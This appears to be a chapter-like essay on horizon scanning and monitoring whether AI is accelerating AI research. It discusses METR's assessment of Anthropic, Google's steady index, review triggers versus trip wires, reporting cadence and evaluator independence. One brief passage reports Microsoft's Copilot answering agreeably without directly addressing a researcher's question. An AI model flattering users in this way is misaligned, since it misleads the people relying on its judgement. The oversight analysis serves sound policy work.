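In the best-known check of a horizon scan, *Ten Years On* reviewed the 15 topics that a global conservation scan had picked in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Hereth and colleagues cite another encouraging result, a long-term Delphi study of health care whose forecasts were right for 14 of 18 developments.

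Eleven out of 15 is a good result, but it leaves out the issues the scan rejected. Suppose, using invented figures, that the scanners had considered 100 issues and that 20 of the 85 they rejected also became important.

| | Became important | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Picked | 11 | 4 |
| Rejected | 20 | 65 |

Their picks would still be far better than chance, since 73% became important compared with 31% of all the issues. But they would have caught only 11 of the 31 issues that became important. The team has to keep its rejected items for anyone to work this out. The conservation scanners also graded their own work, and outsiders might have been less generous about what counts as a moderate effect.

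Some issues never reach the log. Once a year, a team can list the five developments that surprised it most and check whether each one was missing from the sources, someone saw it but didn't log it, or it got a low score, because each problem needs a different fix.

How soon to review the items found in a scan depends on the field. Hines followed six issues for five years after a scan for the US Forest Service and concluded that change is much slower than people think. But forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, so a ten-year review would come far too late. Reviewing each item after six months and again after two years seems more sensible.

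### What AI adds to scanning

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries and found that two-thirds already used AI in some part of their work (World Economic Forum, *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us*, 2025). AI can read far more than people can, in more languages, and is well suited to merging duplicate items and suggesting how to group them. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling et al., 2026) recommends using AI agents to cover more kinds of risk and human experts to judge those risks in context.

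It is less clear whether AI can recognise a weak signal. Tse finds that AI underrates recent or local events because its training data contain little about them. Models can also be too agreeable. When researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot whether an eye infection in cattle was a weak signal for human health, it treated the infection as one without directly answering the question.

In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could spot the early signs of past research trends. They took 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024 and searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for ideas that were rare at first and then spread. Two researchers checked the candidates and kept 66. One was letting language models look up documents before they answer. Seven AI systems then had to name the early signs for each topic, using only evidence from before 2024.

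The best system's top ten guesses covered 18.5% of the signals. Its F1 score, which also penalizes wrong guesses, was 10.1%. More searching helped only up to a point. One system covered 6.6% of the signals without searching the literature, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searches, and 10.4% with no limit on rounds.

These scores partly understate how well the systems did. Two people reviewed 100 of the "wrong" answers, and one found 57% of them plausible while the other found 49%. But the test was also easier than real scanning, because the systems were given the topics that would later become important, which real scanners don't know in advance. The training data for some systems also probably included the outcome. The test didn't include GPT-6 or its successors, which may do better, although a DeepSeek model from 2025 got the top score, beating the newer GPT-5.4.

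A team that uses AI to filter its sources should therefore check a sample of what the filter rejects. Suppose the AI rejects 2,000 items in a month, and a reviewer who reads 50 of them at random would have kept three. At that rate, the filter loses about 120 useful items a month. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be half or double that, but even 60 would be too many.

The team should also record which model it used, what instructions it gave, and at which step it used the model, since a change in any of these can create a false trend, as it can in incident counts. O'Keefe, Eastaugh and Marshall (2026) point out in *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* that scanning organisations are adopting AI without reporting standards designed for their work.

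## Combining the evidence and deciding when to act

A team that follows several kinds of evidence will eventually find that they conflict. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wasn't significantly speeding up its AI research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The two companies' best models were about equally capable, so a government that wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI development can't just pick one finding.

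*Triangulation* means comparing evidence from methods that fail in different ways. A team can do it in five steps:

1. *List the rival explanations.* Include dull ones, such as a change in how someone measured the trend.
2. *Ask what each source would show under each explanation.* A source that would show the same thing under all of them can't help choose between them, however reliable it is.
3. *Check whether the sources share data or interests.* If they do, their agreement means less.
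4. *State a range.* Say how much of it comes from data and how much from judgement.
5. *Say what would change the judgement,* and when that evidence is due.

Treating sources as independent when they share data makes a conclusion look too certain. Suppose a team thinks AI and hiring are equally likely to have caused a speed-up. It then finds that the staff's interview answers and the usage records are each three times as likely if AI was the cause as if hiring was. If the two sources are independent, the odds in favor of AI rise to 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. If the staff were only repeating what they had read in the records, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

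Shared sourcing is easiest to spot in news coverage. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) both reported the doubling within a day or so, but both got it from METR, so a team should count all three as one source. News coverage also loses details. The summary at the top of the Scripps News story says that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

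### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmarks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to test the unreleased models itself.

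METR therefore independently analyzed data that came almost entirely from one company. This protects readers from flattering conclusions that the company might draw from sound data, but much less from data that are wrong or incomplete.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, so a longer gap between internal use and release wouldn't distort the trend. METR then compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

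| Version of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out a very small speed-up.

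Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent speed-up isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores may be a better guide to real progress than theirs.

The choice of baseline also matters. About two-thirds of METR's comparison period falls after September 2024, when progress on the public index had already sped up. If both findings are right, Anthropic's doubling came on top of that earlier acceleration. But Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

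METR settled on "about twice" by weighing the index together with interviews and internal measures that it couldn't publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the figure. METR had also calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private version of the company's August risk report. Anthropic supplied the data for both the 1.9 and 1.97 figures, so they are not independent confirmations.

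Other figures from inside the company were much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The eightfold rise in merged code also looks dramatic, although Anthropic itself says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Both figures can be compatible with a doubling of progress. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work 12 times and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole gets done faster by a factor of

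1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ 12)

With *f* at 55%, the result is only 2. The other 45% might be time spent waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It argues partly by elimination, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

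In the interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more of them. But another researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Fifteen interviews at one company can show that AI contributes in this way, but they can't establish what percentage it contributes.

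METR did not find that AI was doing the research alone. Bot Mutiny reports that AI couldn't yet do major work on its own in the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". A test that didn't depend on Anthropic's data supports this. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The test covers only one innovation so far, but it suggests that AI is more likely to be speeding people up than replacing them.

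The 80% is also easy to misread as a measure of how much AI helps, when it is AI's share of the extra progress. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI adds the equivalent of 0.8 years of progress at the old pace each year. If the pace is 1.3 times what it was, AI adds 0.24 years, and if it has tripled, 1.6 years. AI's contribution therefore varies nearly sevenfold across these cases, although its share is 80% in each.

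A better test would look at when progress speeds up. If AI is the main cause, this should happen soon after staff get a better internal model. If hiring is the main cause, it should follow growth in headcount, probably after new hires have had some months of training. METR saw data on both, but the public can't make this comparison.

### What the redactions cost

A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that Anthropic didn't let METR publish, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

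Readers can follow the argument as far as an index that rose between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, but they can't check how METR got from there to "about twice", or to 80%. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have settled on 1.5 times from the same evidence.

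Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That's a serious reason, since publishing the details might cause some of the acceleration people worry about. A second evaluator could see the same evidence under the same conditions, without knowing METR's answer, and publish only its range. If the two ranges were close, readers would have much more reason to trust them, and the details would stay confidential.

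Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. So another possible explanation is that capability research sped up because it got a larger share of compute, even if total compute didn't grow faster.

### Google's steady line

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were being automated while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

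In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Kavukcuoglu and the report can both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google's researchers used to produce 10 points of progress a year, and that without AI they would now produce only 7 because the easier ideas have run out. If AI adds 3 points, the index keeps rising by 10 a year without accelerating, yet AI is responsible for 30% of the progress. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't helping. The two statements also had different purposes. A safety report is used to decide whether a model needs more safeguards, while an executive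 talking about new products has a strong incentive to stress how advanced they are.

The explanations for Anthropic's speed-up can now be tried on both companies.

| Explanation | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research wherever models are good enough | Fits: researchers try many more ideas | Fits only if the effect was smaller, came later or made up for a slowdown |
| Faster growth in training compute | METR ruled it out | May explain part of Argon's above-trend score |
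| Hiring or better organisation | One researcher put hiring first | The company credits organisational investment |
| Catching up with rivals | Slow stretch before late 2025 | Argon narrowed the gap, but the longer trend was steady |
| Different measures | Its own index, with tests close to saturation | Another in-house index |

A company can improve faster than the frontier by catching up, which is often overlooked. If the frontier gains 14 points a year and a company that starts 7 points behind draws level within a year, the company gains 21 points, or 1.5 times the frontier's pace, even though the frontier hasn't sped up. This would help explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. If so, Anthropic's pace should drop back now that its models are at the frontier.

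No single explanation fits both companies well. The most likely combination is that AI now helps research at both, and that the effect is easier to see at Anthropic because it had stronger models. Stewart reported in October that Argon, which tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the public index, had brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. If Google's researchers mostly use Google's own models, they worked with weaker models for much of the year. Some of Anthropic's measured speed-up probably also comes from catching up or from its slow baseline.

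A monitoring team might record its judgement like this:

> Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks has probably risen by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5 since October 2025. AI probably caused more than half of the rise. There is no good evidence yet of a similar rise at Google. The estimate should come down if Anthropic's next two major models fall back to the earlier trend. It should go up if Google's index steepens in 2027, or if a second evaluator sees the redacted evidence and agrees with METR. The next review is in March 2027.

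The range is a little lower than METR's because an outsider can't see the evidence that persuaded METR to discount the low figures.

### Triggers for a review

An estimate like this is useful only if someone has decided what to do at each level. Sarma and colleagues recommend writing contingency plans and setting explicit triggers for reassessing them. A trigger has to be concrete and observable. Their two examples are AI that can complete multiweek software projects alone and AI that has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. If either appears, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off.

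Setting triggers in advance stops people from shifting their standards as the evidence comes in. It also guards against planning for the future that seems most comfortable, a habit Sarma and colleagues warn about. Planning can start before experts agree on how likely an outcome is, as it does when defence ministries prepare for a possible war.

But neither example is ready to use. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure a time horizon above 16 hours, so for much of 2026 its time-horizon test couldn't have shown whether AI had reached multiweek projects. Nobody reports what share of AI research AI has substantially automated. Google's 88% describes code changes, and a change counts the same whether it took a human two minutes of steering or all day. A trigger needs as detailed a definition as any other indicator.

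Both of their triggers lead to a revision of assumptions, whereas a *trip wire* would automatically set off a fixed action, such as a pause in training. Measurement errors make automatic action risky. Suppose readings of a company's speed-up have a typical error of 0.3, slightly less than METR's interval implies.

| True speed-up | Chance of a reading above 2 | Chance of a reading above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
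| 1.0 | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| 1.8 | 25% | 84% |
| 2.2 | 75% | 99% |

A trip wire at 2 would mistakenly pause a company at 1.8 a quarter of the time and miss a company at 2.2 just as often. A review trigger at 1.5 would catch the company at 2.2 almost every time and the one at 1.8 about five times in six. The review trigger would also go off in 5% of readings at companies that hadn't sped up at all, but an unnecessary review does far less harm than an unnecessary pause.

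### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's August risk report is a test case for these ideas. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

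METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by that date.

This case shows why a trip wire can be hard to use. If the threshold is a factor of 2, as the report's wording suggests, a reading of 1.97 is 1.5% below it, and the uncertainty in the reading is many times larger than that gap. The company that calculates the figure would also have to act on it. And crossing the threshold would have stopped work on models that both Anthropic and METR considered low-risk.

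A review trigger at 1.5 would have worked better. It would have gone off at 1.97 without any argument about decimals, and the reviewers would have considered the important question of how dangerous the models were.

But unlike trip wires, reviews let people under commercial pressure talk themselves out of acting, one reasonable step at a time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi expects that if a company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Even so, he would like companies to honour a threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a threshold is a commitment. If a company can always explain a crossing away, outsiders learn nothing from the threshold's existence.

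A government can combine the two by making the review automatic and reversing the burden of proof afterwards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any developer whose estimated speed-up passes 1.5 has to open its evidence to an independent panel within 30 days. Passing that level triggers only a review, so a small error in the estimate wouldn't force a developer to pause. If the panel can't show within another 60 days that the true figure is below 2, a stricter reporting duty takes effect unless the minister publishes reasons for waiving it.

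Actions that take little effort and are easy to reverse can have lower triggers than more demanding ones. Asking a company for monthly figures needs little justification, but stopping a training run needs a lot, and a single index should never be enough for that.

### How often to report

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's August report covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. It came out about two weeks after the period ended. If reports come out every six months with a two-week delay, the newest public evidence is three and a half months old on average and six and a half at worst. Monthly reports with the same delay would reduce this to one month on average and one and a half at worst.

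The outside check took longer. On 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, METR published its doubts about the models Anthropic had on that earlier date. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the old pace, it would have made more progress in those 113 days than it used to make in seven months. Anthropic had newer models by November, and METR (2026) had assessed one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, by the start of September.

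Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow. They want monitors to follow several leading indicators in real time, more like financial traders. But monthly judgments about whether progress has sped up would mostly reflect noise, because the public index moves only a little over one point a month (14 points a year), while the uncertainty interval for a single frontier model is about six points wide.

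A sensible schedule would be to publish raw readings monthly and a judgement about the trend every quarter, with an immediate notice when a developer starts using a much stronger model internally. The full assessment could come once or twice a year. METR's took about 27 person-weeks, so covering three companies every quarter would need roughly seven full-time people. The assessments also have to use the same method each time so their results can be compared. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face similarly said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

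### Who pays and who may publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. It relies on outside funding, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

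Money aside, METR depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do this work, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Some METR staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would usually have to step aside.

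For example, METR disclosed in the assessment that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Disclosure helps readers judge the result, but it doesn't remove the problem, because people in a small field will always move between evaluators and companies.

Gyges is right about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. That doesn't make METR's work worthless. METR publicly contradicted the company on its own threshold and complained about the redactions, which a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have done.

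The right to publish has varied between pieces of work, even within three months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms the company had agreed to before it announced wider access.

| METR's work | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Could review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
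| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Assessment of R&D acceleration, 5 November | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The terms that gave Anthropic the most power led to no redactions, while the more generous terms led to many. This is likely because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the company's risk report, while the November team had seen research secrets. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that a company may want to hide, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open the company is.

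The most valuable term is probably METR's right to disclose whether a redaction affected its conclusions. Without it, readers wouldn't have known how much was missing. A contract should also let the evaluator disclose that a company refused a request or canceled a check, as Anthropic did with the compute split.

A permanent monitor would be safer as a public body with a legal right to the data than as an organisation that relies on voluntary access. It could pay evaluators from general taxes or a levy on developers, choose them itself and rotate them every few years. Sarma and colleagues want universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships all to be able to check influential forecasts, so that this capacity doesn't depend on any one institution. A public body has interests too, especially if its minister has promised that AI will bring growth, so a non-profit that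 can contradict it is still worth having.

### When a published trend changes what it measures

The best-known case of a forecast affecting its own subject is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to plan around it, and from the 1990s they used shared roadmaps to work out when each new generation of equipment had to be ready. A company that fell behind could expect to lose customers to one that kept up. The forecast therefore helped keep the trend going, though no one can tell how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

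A published doubling time for AI could work in the same way. Investors may fund the computing power that seems necessary to keep up with the trend, and a company that sees its rivals ahead of the trend may hurry to catch up. People can also respond to a trend by slowing it down. In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and the first reason he gave was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. If companies or governments act on that warning and progress slows, the forecast behind it will look wrong even though it was useful.

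Thresholds also affect how companies report their results. Once a company has said what it will do at a factor of 2, it has a reason to describe its results relative to that number, and it can truthfully say "not yet by a factor of 2" when its estimate is 1.97. Publishing the estimate with its range, instead of only whether it crosses the threshold, removes most of the benefit of careful wording.

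A monitoring team can look for these effects by keeping part of its evidence private. If developers start training for a published index, scores on it should rise faster than scores on similar private tasks. The team should also mark on its charts when it published each trend or threshold, so that analysts can later check whether the trend changed soon afterwards. Finding the cause of a change is harder, because people often publish a trend just when it has become interesting for other reasons.
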